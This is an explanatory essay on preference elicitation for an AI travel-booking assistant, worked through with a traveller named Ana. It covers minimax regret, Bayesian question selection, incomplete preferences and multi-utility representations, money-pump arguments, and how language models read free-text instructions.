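With *direct ratings*, the assistant asks for the number itself, such as how good a day flight is on a scale from 0 to 100. One answer gives a lot of information if it is accurate. But Boutilier and colleagues note that people often struggle to put numbers on their preferences and are typically better at comparing outcomes. In user studies by Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), people who wanted to add detail to a rating preferred to express a feeling about the item rather than use a finer scale. They also didn't want to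 make extra effort where it seemed unnecessary.

An assistant can work with approximate ratings and does not need to ask for all of them. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, studied auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods. With ten goods there are 1,023 bundles to value. Their program skipped every question whose answer it could infer, for example from the assumption that adding an item never makes a bundle worth less. In simulations, the share of possible questions it had to ask shrank towards zero as the number of goods grew, though in the worst case the number of questions still grows exponentially. Hudson and Sandholm also let bidders give approximate values and refine them only when the outcome depended on it. Ana could likewise say that a day flight is worth between $20 and $80.

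In a *comparison*, Ana says which of two options she prefers. She doesn't have to give numbers, but her answer doesn't show how much better the preferred option is. Comparisons are also easy only if the options are simple. Braziunas and Boutilier cite marketing research suggesting that people can meaningfully compare options on no more than five or six attributes, and two real itineraries may well differ on more. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore ask mostly about one group of attributes at a time. For example, Ana would choose between an aisle and a window seat on a day flight, with everything else equal.

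*Trade-off questions* take the form "would you pay $50 more to fly by day?". A yes means that flying by day is worth at least $50 to the traveller, and a no means that it is worth at most that. Decision analysts traditionally use chances instead of money, though few travellers have ever thought about flights in this way. An analyst might ask Ana whether she would rather have the one-stop day flight ($80) for certain or a gamble between the best flight ($130) and the worst ($0). She should switch to the gamble when the chance of the best flight exceeds 80/130, or about 62%.

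Money is easier to think about than gambles, and it puts every group on the same scale. With gambles, the assistant needs to ask up to two extra questions per group, about complete options, to make the groups comparable. But when the assistant asks about money, it has to make clear whose money it means. Ana may happily pay $50 for a day flight if her employer reimburses the fare.

Braziunas and Boutilier expect people to answer comparisons more quickly, accurately and easily than trade-off questions. Both kinds are hard to answer when the options are nearly equal. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating "I don't know" as evidence that the two utilities are close, which is more sensible than forcing an answer and recording it as a firm preference.

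### Minimax regret

Suppose the assistant knows only that, on a work trip, a day flight is worth $20 to $80 more to Ana than an overnight flight, and a direct flight is worth $40 to $60 more than a one-stop flight. Call these differences d and s. If the assistant finds a one-stop day flight and a direct overnight flight at the same price, each with the seat she prefers for that time of day, either could be better for her, because d could be larger or smaller than s.

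Minimax regret is a rule for choosing in this position. Let U be the set of all utility functions that fit what the assistant knows. (The set describes the assistant's ignorance, not indecision on Ana's part.) The regret of choosing x when x′ was available is, at worst,

R(x, x′) = max [u(x′) − u(x)], over all u in U.

The *maximum regret* of x is the largest such figure over all available x′, and the rule is to choose the option whose maximum regret is smallest. The method then goes as follows:

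1. Compute the smallest maximum regret.
2. If it is below a set tolerance, choose that option and stop.
3. Otherwise ask a question, remove from U every function that conflicts with the answer, and return to step 1.

Boutilier and colleagues also stop when no question would reduce the regret enough to be worth asking. *RIGA* (2023) points out that with a tolerance of zero, the loop ends with an option that is certain to be the best.

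For Ana, the one-stop day flight is worst if d is 20 and s is 60, and the direct overnight flight is worst if d is 80 and s is 40. Either choice risks $40 of regret. The assistant therefore asks whether a day flight is worth at least $50 more to her than an overnight one:

| Ana's answer | Range of d | Regret of one-stop by day | Regret of direct overnight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not yet asked | $20–80 | 60 − 20 = $40 | 80 − 40 = $40 | either |
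| yes | $50–80 | 60 − 50 = $10 | 80 − 40 = $40 | one-stop by day |
| no | $20–50 | 60 − 20 = $40 | 50 − 40 = $10 | direct overnight |

That one question cuts the worst regret from $40 to $10, whatever she answers. Asking instead whether a direct flight is worth at least $50 would have cut it only to $30, because the range for stops was already narrow.

The $50 question follows what Boutilier and colleagues call the *current solution* strategy. The assistant takes the option it would choose now and the rival that could cause the most regret. It finds the widest range among the numbers these two options involve and asks about the midpoint of that range. A simpler strategy always halves the widest range in the whole model. This guarantees steady progress, but the widest range may concern flights that nobody sells.

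Ana could also choose between the two flights, which would cut the regret to zero for this booking, but the $50 question can be more useful later. Suppose she answers no to it, and on her next work trip a day flight costs $45 more than an otherwise identical overnight flight. The assistant books the overnight flight, with a worst regret of $5. If it had learned only that she preferred the direct overnight flight last time, d could be as high as $60 and the worst regret would be $15.

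The method looks only one question ahead, which Boutilier and colleagues list as one of its drawbacks. In Ana's example, after she has said yes to $50, no single question about d alone or s alone is guaranteed to bring the regret below $10, so the assistant would stop. But two questions would guarantee a regret below $10. The assistant could first ask whether a day flight is worth at least $60. If she says yes, the regret is zero. If she says no, it can ask whether a direct flight is worth at least $55, and either answer brings the worst regret down to $5.

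A more basic objection is that an option the assistant doesn't choose can change its decision. Suppose the assistant hasn't asked Ana any questions yet, and the one-stop day flight is $5 cheaper than the direct overnight flight. The one-stop flight's worst regret is then $35, against $45 for the overnight flight, so the assistant chooses the one-stop. Now the airline adds a direct overnight flight with extra legroom for $40 more than the plain one, and Ana may value the legroom at anything from nothing to $60. The worst regret of the one-stop flight rises to $55, because the new flight might be worth that much more to her after the difference in price. The plain overnight flight's worst regret stays at $45, so the assistant switches to it, even though neither of the original flights has changed and Ana thinks the same of them as before.

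### Probabilities over utilities

A Bayesian assistant doesn't treat everything within the range alike. It starts with a probability distribution over Ana's possible utility functions, called a *prior*, and updates it after each answer. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and it values a question q by how much the answer should improve that choice:

value of q = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₓ E[u(x) | r] − maxₓ E[u(x)],

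where r runs over the possible answers. Suppose that every value of d from $20 to $80 is equally likely, and so is every value of s from $40 to $60. Both flights then have an expected value of $50. If Ana says that a day flight is worth at least $50, its expected value rises to $65 and the assistant books it. If she says no, it falls to $35 and the assistant books the direct flight, which is still worth $50. The average of 65 and 50 is $57.50, so the question is worth $7.50.

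Knowing both numbers exactly would be worth about $7.78, so after one question Ana's expected loss is only 28 cents, though she could still lose as much as $10. A Bayesian assistant would have little reason to ask more, but one that tolerates at most $5 of regret would keep asking.

The prior can also make a question less valuable. If the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a day flight is worth $50 or more to Ana, the flight's expected value is $59 before she answers, and the same question is worth only $3. An assistant that values the time she would spend answering at more than $3 will book the day flight without asking. If the day flight is worth less than $50 to her, that decision could cost her as much as $40.

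Boutilier and colleagues give several reasons to prefer minimax regret. Good priors over the utility functions of many different people are hard to construct, and ranges are easier to obtain. A choice that is nearly optimal on average doesn't help someone for whom it turns out badly. In procurement, clients have objected to probabilistic assurances because they wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might miss. Critics reply that minimax regret is too cautious because it gives an extremely unlikely utility function as much influence as a plausible one.

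Which consideration matters more depends on the purchase. For someone who flies every week, small losses even out and the average is a sensible guide. For an expensive nonrefundable ticket, limiting the loss is worth a few more questions. An assistant can also use probabilities to pick the questions and regret to make the final choice. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves that, for both methods, the best set of options to recommend, if the person will pick one of them, is also the best set to use as a question. An assistant can therefore serve Ana and learn about her preferences at the same time by showing her a shortlist of two good flights.

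### How many questions in practice

Published experiments have used much larger problems than Ana's. The car-rental problem in the table below has 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. Boutilier and colleagues used a version with 150 unknown numbers, and Braziunas and Boutilier used one with 378 in both of their papers.

| Experiment | Method | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
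| Car rental, 150 numbers (Boutilier and colleagues) | minimax regret | 80 | worst regret fell from 18% of the best utility to under 2% |
| Real estate (Boutilier and colleagues) | minimax regret | about 120 | from 40% to under 5% |
| Car rental, 378 numbers (Braziunas and Boutilier) | minimax regret | under 40 | from 0.30 to 0.05 |
| Car rental, 378 numbers (Braziunas and Boutilier) | Bayesian | 50 | average error fell by at least half |

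These figures don't show which method is better because they measure different things. Worst-case regret starts high and falls quickly as the ranges narrow, whereas the Bayesian experiment measured actual loss, which was only about 2% to 13% before the first question.

The experiments show that the choice of questions matters a great deal. In the Bayesian experiment, even 100 random questions reduced the error by 20% at best. In the car-rental and real-estate problems, always halving the widest range did much worse than the current solution strategy, because it wasted questions on products that didn't exist. Comparisons within a group, which are easy to answer, were very effective for about the first ten questions. Braziunas and Boutilier needed questions about complete options only to bring the regret to zero.

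Eighty questions are still far too many for renting a car. Boutilier and colleagues concede that their longest runs, about 160 questions, may be too long for ordinary consumer choices and better suited to high-stakes ones. Ana's table has only five differences to learn, and a single booking usually depends on two or three of them. In these experiments, a program answered every question without mistakes, using randomly drawn utility functions, so the results don't show whether real people could answer 80 such questions accurately.

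### Where the numbers mislead

A filled-in table doesn't show which numbers are more certain than others. The 70 for a day flight could come from careful questioning or from the assistant's guess, and the sum is the same either way. The assistant can avoid this problem by keeping ranges or probabilities instead of having a language model read Ana's note and write down exact weights. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (2026) tested a similar use of a language model with rental flats in two European cities. The model interviewed the user, and the system then refined its estimate by asking for comparisons. When the model specified the weights directly, the results were worse than with a fixed prior that was the same for everyone. When its output was used as a probability distribution, the system ranked pairs of flats 25% more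 accurately. The interview contained useful information, but not enough to justify exact weights.

Wrong answers do more damage to ranges than to probabilities. Suppose a day flight is worth $70 to Ana and a direct one $50, but she misreads the question and answers no. The assistant removes every value above $50, books the direct overnight flight and reports a worst regret of $10, when her actual regret is $20. The range no longer contains the true value, and no later answer can restore it. The assistant is also unlikely to notice, because under the strategies of Boutilier and colleagues it never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. A Bayesian assistant that allows for a 10% error rate would book the same flight, but it would keep some probability on the higher values, which her later answers could raise.

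A person's answers can vary without being mistakes. Bigot and colleagues give the example of someone who usually, but not always, wants parmesan with pasta bolognese. If the assistant treats every exception as an error, it will look for a fixed number that doesn't exist.

The most serious problem is a wrong assumption about which attributes interact, because it affects every calculation that follows. All the experiments above took the groups as given. Suppose a direct flight is worth $50 more to Ana than a one-stop flight by day but $100 more overnight, because changing planes at three in the morning is far worse than changing at noon. Her table has no group with both stops and time, so if the assistant asked her about stops on day flights, it recorded $50 for both cases. Leaving the seat aside, it then values a direct overnight flight at $50 and a one-stop day flight at $70, and it books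 the one-stop flight with a calculated regret of zero. The direct overnight flight is actually worth $100 to her, so she loses $30.

All five rows of her CP-net are still true in this case. All else equal, she prefers direct flights to one-stop flights and, for work, day flights to overnight ones. The CP-net leaves these two flights incomparable, which would give the assistant a reason to ask her, but the utility function ranks them wrongly and gives no sign that anything is missing. To find the error, the assistant would have to ask what a direct flight is worth to her both overnight and by day, which it has no reason to do unless it already suspects that the answers might differ.

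## What to do where the principal has no settled preference

Ana's CP-net does not rank a one-stop day flight against a direct overnight flight, and the network doesn't show why. She may have a preference that nobody asked her about, she may not have made up her mind, or she may have thought hard about both flights and found that she can't rank them. Her assistant has to handle the booking differently in each case.

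### Three kinds of gap

If Ana has known for years that she would rather change planes than sleep in a seat, but her list didn't cover this, the assistant needs to ask her only one question.

If the principal has never gone straight from an overnight flight to a meeting, she may have no idea how much a night in bed is worth to her, and asking again won't help. The assistant might help by telling her that the flight lands at 5:40 a.m. and that her hotel has no rooms ready before 3 p.m.

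For harder choices, asking the person a question or giving them more information may not help. Suppose Ana is on a work trip in the city where her father lives, and she needs a flight home. The direct overnight flight gets her home for her daughter's birthday breakfast. The one-stop flight leaves the next morning, giving her another evening with her ill father. She knows all the relevant facts and still can't say which flight is better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such a pair a *preferential gap*, meaning that the person prefers neither option but doesn't find them equally good either. The paper cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

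An assistant that finds a blank in its record of the principal's preferences can easily mistake missing data for a real inability to compare the options. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, point out a similar problem in research on voting, where researchers often treat voters' preferences as incomplete only because the data are, even when they are confident that every voter has a full ranking.

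"I don't know" can also mean "I don't mind". Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tells the two apart by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. The assistant could ask Ana whether $10 off the one-stop flight would make her choose it, as it would if she didn't mind which flight she took.

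Boutilier and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" is evidence of nearly equal utilities, but the same test shows a problem with this. The inference is a good guess when the options are nearly tied, but someone with a preferential gap can still have no preference after a large discount on one option. The test also doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from an unformed preference, because $10 may not sway someone who is still making up her mind either. To tell these two apart, the assistant can only give Ana the facts and some time, and see whether she still can't choose.

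### A set of utility functions

A single utility function can't represent a preferential gap, because unequal utilities would imply a preference between the two options and equal utilities can contradict the person's other preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* uses the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, even though the person prefers pepperoni.

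The usual solution is to use several utility functions at once. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed a theory of utility that does not assume people can compare every pair of options. He considered that assumption "perhaps the most questionable" of the standard axioms, and found it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. One of his theorems was false as first stated, but in a correction two years later he showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

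Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the theory the form that economists now use. Let p and q be gambles (a certain outcome counts as a gamble with only one result), and let U be a set of utility functions. Then

p ⪰ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average utility of p according to u. One option is strictly better if it is at least as good under every function and better under at least one. If two functions disagree about which option is better, the options are incomparable. Dubra and colleagues proved that preferences have such a *multi-utility representation* if they satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, given a technical condition on the set of prizes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, showed that for gambles with finitely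 many possible results, a similar theorem holds when the outcomes can be put in a list, but can fail when there are too many to list. Flights on sale always fit in a list.

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) shows that, for finitely many options, the full set of utility functions that fit a person's ranking recovers that ranking exactly, including the pairs of options it leaves unranked. A CP-net also relies on agreement among all members of a set, but the members are rankings instead of utility functions.

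Suppose Ana has thought about her work trips and can say only that a day flight is worth $20 to $80 more to her than an overnight one, and a direct flight $40 to $60 more than a one-stop. Each pair of values within these ranges gives one utility function. At the same fare, the one-stop day flight is anywhere from $40 worse to $40 better than the direct overnight flight, so the two are incomparable. If the one-stop flight is $10 cheaper, it is between $30 worse and $50 better, so the two are still incomparable. If it is $50 cheaper, it is at least $10 better under every function, so the assistant can book it.

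The same ranges described the assistant's ignorance when it was using minimax regret. In that case, Ana had an exact value for a day flight and the assistant didn't know it. The assistant could narrow the range by asking her, the average over the range was an estimate of her actual value, and a wrong guess cost her a definite sum. If the range describes Ana's own preferences, she can't answer whether a day flight is worth at least $50, or she makes up an answer to be helpful. The average doesn't estimate anything, and whichever flight the assistant books, she loses by some of her standards and gains by others. The formula is the same in both cases, so the assistant has to record separately whether a range describes its own ignorance or Ana's unsettled preferences.

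Multi-utility representations also lead to a disputed result about gambles. Suppose Ana has a return ticket with a one-stop day flight out and a direct overnight flight back. The airline offers her $5 to let a coin toss make both flights one-stop by day or both direct overnight. If the values of the two journeys simply add up, every function in her set makes the offer worth exactly $5 more than her ticket on average, so on this representation the assistant should accept. But she prefers neither possible result to her current ticket, even with the $5. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) uses a similar case with apples and oranges to argue that one gamble can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, which would rule out preferring the coin toss. Given rich enough incomplete preferences and some other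 plausible conditions, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom, which every multi-utility representation satisfies. An assistant that accepted the offer without asking Ana would be relying on independence, which is contested here, to gain her $5.

### Rules for choosing anyway

The most permissive rule is to pick any option that no other available option beats under every function. On a single occasion this never wastes Ana's money, but it allows some odd choices. Suppose a return trip costs $5 more if she mixes day and overnight flights than if she takes the same kind both ways. No other ticket beats the mixed one under every function, so the assistant may buy it. Yet the mixed ticket doesn't come first under any function, because Ana would do better with two flights of whichever kind she leans towards. A stricter rule would allow only options that come first under at least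 one function.

The assistant could also follow a default, such as keeping the current booking unless something clearly better turns up. People often behave this way, and Leonetti mentions research linking incomplete preferences to status quo bias. But the outcome then depends on which flight the assistant happened to find first, and a seller who knows the default can try to have its flight found first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a system may reliably promote some outcomes over others before the person has formed any preference between them. If the assistant picks the cheaper flight whenever Ana has no preference, then after fifty trips she will have travelled like someone who prefers cheap flights. This objection is much weaker if she chose the default herself.

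Averaging the utility functions always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In one of Ana's utility functions, a day flight is worth $20 and a direct flight $60. In another, they are worth $80 and $40. Compared with the direct overnight flight, the one-stop day flight is $40 worse under the first function and $40 better under the second, so the two flights tie on average. But multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents. If the assistant rescales each function so that the best and worst combinations of stops and time are one unit apart, the differences become −40/80 and +40/120. These average about −0.08, so the overnight flight now ranks higher.

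Even without the problem of scale, a tie is a poor substitute for a missing preference. Nishimura and Ok look for the complete ranking whose choices, across all possible menus, differ least from those of an incomplete ranking. In one case, options are graded on two attributes, and one option ranks above another only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. The closest complete ranking then orders options by the sum of their grades. For Ana's four combinations of stops and time, this ties the two mixed flights and leaves the acceptable choices in every menu unchanged. But once fares are included, a $1 discount breaks the tie, although a $10 discount left Ana undecided.

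*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) gives another reason not to average. It studies a planner who acts for several people, each with a set of utility functions. If everyone has the same set, and the planner respects both their shared preferences and their shared refusals to call one option at least as good as another, the planner must adopt the whole set. Ana is one person, not a group, but it would be strange if her assistant could ignore her reservations more freely than a planner could ignore a group's.

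The remaining option is for the assistant to hand the choice back to Ana. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant does this with hard choices, helping the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. Ana will have no more reason than the assistant had to pick one flight over the other. But she can commit herself to one, which a coin toss by the assistant can't do for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count acts of will like this commitment among people's reasons for acting.

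She would probably find this tiresome for an ordinary work trip, where a default she chose herself is good enough. But the assistant should not pick the flight when the choice determines whether she sees her father or her daughter.

### Paying $310 for a $300 flight

Picking arbitrarily can cost the principal money when the assistant makes a series of choices. Suppose the assistant holds a refundable booking for Ana on a one-stop day flight at $300. A direct overnight flight becomes available at the same fare. The two are incomparable, so the assistant may switch, and it does. Later it finds the one-stop flight available at $310. Under Ana's utility functions, this is between $50 worse and $30 better than the overnight flight, so these two are also incomparable, and the assistant switches back. Ana now has her original flight but has paid $10 more for it.

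If the assistant tosses a coin whenever two flights are incomparable, a quarter of the time it will switch flights twice and end up back on the original flight at a higher fare. The average cost is $2.50. The pattern comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses it to argue that rational people have no preferential gaps, meaning pairs of options they can't compare. He concedes that it would be a poor way to exploit someone, because the victim may refuse the second trade. But if an assistant rebooks automatically, ordinary fare changes can cause the same loss without anyone trying to exploit it.

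Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. When the assistant moved to the overnight flight, it turned down the one-stop flight at $300. The same flight at $310 is worse, so the assistant keeps the overnight flight. This violates none of Ana's preferences, because she doesn't prefer the $310 flight to the overnight one.

Thornley shows that the policy never forces the assistant to take the worse of two flights, if strict preferences are transitive and the assistant knows in advance which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the policy ruled out flight B, because B is worse than the rejected flight A, and left only flight C, which is worse than B. Then C would also be worse than A, and an assistant that had foreseen this would have kept A.

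Airlines don't announce their future fares, so the assistant may reject a $300 flight and then find that the overnight flight is cancelled and every remaining flight is worse than the one it rejected. The policy would then forbid all of them. A practical version would avoid flights worse than a rejected one only while the assistant has an alternative. The assistant also needs a log of rejected flights as well as a record of preferences.

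Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a formal rule for choosing among whole plans instead of single options, meant to keep an agent from ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, a choice rule for incomplete preferences that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*.

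Gustafsson's case against such remedies rests on the principle that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, unless the fault lies in the person's beliefs or preferences. Neither the first switch nor taking the $310 flight instead of the overnight flight looks irrational in itself, so he argues that the fault is in having a preferential gap. Włodek Rabinowicz offers a counterexample that fits Ana's flights exactly. If we treat her as undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts the overnight flight first and one that puts it last, then one ranking supports the first switch and the other supports the second, but both count the two switches together as a loss. Gustafsson replies that the irrationality of a whole sequence doesn't steer anyone away from it at any particular moment.

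This reply is weaker against an assistant than against a person, because at the second switch the assistant still has the rejected $300 fare in its log and is answerable to Ana for the total she pays.

Another criticism is that the remedy closes the gap in practice, because an assistant that will always keep the overnight flight over the $310 flight acts just as if Ana preferred it. One commenter on Petersen's post objects that his rule merely moves this effect to the start, when the agent settles on a plan. The objection matters to people who want to build AI systems with lasting preferential gaps, for instance so that a system has no preference about when someone shuts it down. The effect seems harmless for a flight booking, as long as the assistant treats the rejection as a fact about this trip. If it enters "prefers direct overnight flights" in Ana's record, an arbitrary pick will influence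 her bookings for years.

### Helping a preference to form

Many of the gaps an assistant finds in a person's preferences probably exist because the person hasn't formed those preferences yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents wrongly treat their users as experts who could state every preference if asked. Their model of a user, COPREF, borrows a distinction from economics between three types of feature. A person can state a preference about a *search* feature straight away, as Ana can about aisle and window seats. She has to see options before she knows what she wants from an *experience* feature, such as a cabin's layout. For a *credence* feature, she needs an explanation first. Ana may not care whether her two flights are on one ticket until she learns that with separate tickets, the second airline may owe her nothing if she misses the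 connection.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature was of the same type for everyone. The study counted any preference that a participant wrote down, so it doesn't show that these preferences would last.

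The same researchers built a benchmark, COSHOP, in which an AI agent helps simulated users find clothes, films or books. Each user has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knows only a few of the features that matter. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, from which the user picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start. When it helped users who were still forming their preferences, they picked the right item only 27.6% of the time.

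Part of that drop comes from having to ask at all, and part from preferences that questions alone can't bring out. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. None of the five models tested volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm what they had already said. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers simply replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones. These models are no longer the strongest available, and another language model played the users and sometimes misread which feature a question was about. But even an agent that is good at searching can't do well on this test if it only asks questions.

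COPREF users are easier to help than real people in some ways. One good example or explanation is always enough for them to form a preference, and they never change their minds. An agent may fail to bring out a preference for wool, but it can't talk the user into polyester instead, because the target item fixes in advance what each preference will be.

### Where helping becomes steering

Real people don't have a target item in mind. An assistant that shows Ana three pleasant overnight cabins and one crowded transfer hall helps her form a preference, but also largely decides what that preference will be. This can happen without anyone intending it. An assistant trained to complete bookings quickly might learn to emphasize how unpleasant it is to change planes just because direct flights take less time to book.

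One option is for the assistant to act on the preferences Ana would have if she were better informed. This works when she is missing a fact, such as the time her hotel room will be ready. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution, but point out that people also change in ways that don't make them better informed. They adapt to what is available, their preferences drift, or they decide to become a different sort of person. Nobody has a settled account of which influences on such changes are legitimate. For flights, a rough check is whether Ana would have reached the same preference if the assistant had shown her the same examples in a different order. If not, the assistant should treat her answer as provisional and not apply it to later trips.

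Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more generally that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a bare ranking leaves out what the assistant would need to extend it to new options. Some values have no common scale, and rationality doesn't require people to invent one (here they rely on Thornley and Petersen). Preferences also change, and they can't settle which version, earlier or later, the assistant should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant: it should be aware of its own ignorance, leave hard choices open, respect the values behind a request, and take other people into account. The reliance on preferences that they criticise seems to be common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on their critique,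 reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on "preferences" instead.

Gustafsson would reject the step about rationality, since he thinks preferential gaps are irrational. Even if he is right, an assistant has to serve people as they are. Another reply is that an assistant always ends up booking something, so one could describe its behaviour as following a complete ranking. That is true but not very informative because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, one can describe even an agent that does nothing as maximising some utility function. The assistant can't use such a description to decide when to stop and ask Ana.

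A stronger objection is that "a good assistant" is vague, and that developers will have to define it by collecting people's judgments, which look a lot like preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that these judgments are about whether the assistant did its job well, not about what the judges want for themselves. They leave it to society to decide what counts as a good assistant. They also say that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences, so their proposal still needs a way to represent them.

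They concede even more about travel, naming travel planning and grocery shopping as narrow tasks in which people are usually willing to weigh cost, time and comfort against each other, so that a single score can be appropriate. This is plausible for most of Ana's trips, where a gap in the record more likely means that nobody asked her or that she hasn't yet faced the trade-off. But it isn't true of the flight home from her father's city. For that flight, the assistant can hold both fares for as long as the airlines allow, tell her when each flight lands and when each hold expires, and wait for her to decide.

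## Free-text instructions read by a language model

Ana's note is about forty words long, and she could write it in a minute or two. With a language model, the assistant can use the note as written, so nobody has to draw a graph, estimate dollar values or decide in advance which attributes count.

### From the note to a booking

A language model continues a text one fragment of a word at a time. When Ana needs a flight, the text might consist of the developer's standing instructions, her note, her request ("I need to be in Chicago on Tuesday for a sales meeting") and a list of flights from a search engine. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, given everything before it, and the fragments it produces together state a choice of flight. The note influences the booking only by making some continuations more likely than others, so the model never has to turn it into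 a ranking.

Those likelihoods come from training on a vast amount of text, much of it about what people want. The model therefore fills the gaps in Ana's note with what it has learned about people in general. This often helps. Ana doesn't mention layovers, for example, but the model can infer that she would want to avoid a nineteen-hour one. However, it fills every gap this way, including those where people's preferences differ. Ana's CP-net doesn't rank a one-stop day flight against a direct overnight flight for work trips. A model with only her note can choose one as confidently as if she had stated the preference.

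A model's default behaviour may also differ from what people do. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips with fixed values, then gave language models the same games. In the medium-difficulty version, the models captured 62% of the possible gains and the people 59%. But GPT-4o made cautious offers that the other players usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer and were refused more often. GPT-4o is now an old model, but any model needs some default way of bargaining when its instructions don't give one.

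Wording unrelated to the preferences can also affect what the assistant does. In *Alex Imas*, an Empiricrafting podcast interview, the behavioural economist Alex Imas warns against thinking of a language model as a database. He argues that if someone gives it $10,000 to spend on a car, the rest of the message affects how it bargains, even if the budget is the only relevant fact. By the same reasoning, Ana could get different flights from a curt note and a chatty one that state the same preferences.

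### A rule to apply or evidence to weigh

Suppose the assistant finds two direct flights for a work trip. One leaves at noon. The other leaves at 7 p.m., lands at 10 p.m. and costs $20 less. Ana wrote, "For work I want to fly by day, because I can't sleep in a seat." The evening flight is neither a daytime flight nor an overnight one.

The assistant can treat her sentence as a rule and book the noon flight, because a flight after dark is not a day flight.

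Or it can treat the sentence as evidence, and ask what someone who wrote it probably wants. Bayes' rule gives the answer an exact form. Let m be the message and u a possible set of preferences. Then

P(u | m) = P(m | u) · P(u) / Σ P(m | u′) · P(u′),

where the sum runs over all the possible sets of preferences u′. P(u) is how common the preferences u are among people like Ana, and P(m | u) is how likely someone with those preferences would be to write this message.

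To keep the arithmetic short, allow only two possibilities. Either Ana minds only the loss of a night's sleep, in which case the evening flight is as good as the noon one, or she dislikes travelling late for work whatever the reason, in which case it is worth $70 less to her. Say that half of all such travellers are of each kind. Of those who mind losing sleep, 30% would write her sentence. Of those who dislike travelling late, only 5% would, because most would give some other reason. The probability that Ana minds only the loss of sleep is then

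0.30 × 0.5 / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 86%.

On average the evening flight costs her 14% of $70, or about $10, which is less than the $20 it saves, so the assistant books it. If she had left out "because I can't sleep in a seat", both kinds of traveller might have been equally likely to write the sentence. In that case the probability would have stayed at 50% and the average cost would have been $35, so the noon flight would have been the better choice.

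Silence is evidence under the same formula, though often weak evidence. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight from Melbourne didn't mention layovers. That would suggest indifference to them only if people who hate long layovers usually remember to rule them out. Most of them probably don't, so P(m | u) is much the same whether or not the traveller minds layovers, and the assistant has to rely on P(u). Since very few people would accept an extremely long wait to save a little money, the assistant should avoid a ticket that involves one.

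A language model doesn't carry out this calculation step by step, and nobody knows the true percentages. But the formula shows where reading for evidence can go wrong. If Ana's preferences are unusual, P(u) is low for them. Someone who enjoys long layovers because they leave time to see another city would have to say so emphatically before the assistant believed it. A rule applies to unusual people in the same way as to everyone else. Ana can also check whether the assistant followed a rule much more easily than whether it made a sensible guess about her. And an assistant that always looks past the literal words for what a person wants may find a reason to disregard almost any instruction.

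The two readings agree when an instruction is firm enough. If Ana writes "never book me on a flight that lands after nine", an assistant that treats her instruction as evidence of what she wants should conclude that she wants a rule, because hardly anyone who would welcome exceptions writes that.

People may also describe the preferences they would like to have instead of the ones they have. In the same interview, Imas mentions a study, still running at the time, in which he and Leo Bernstein measure people's preferences and then ask them to program an agent to make the same kinds of choices for them. The participants give the agent more patient and high-minded preferences than their own. A note is then good evidence of how Ana wants her assistant to choose, but weaker evidence of what she would choose herself.

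### What a note can and cannot hold

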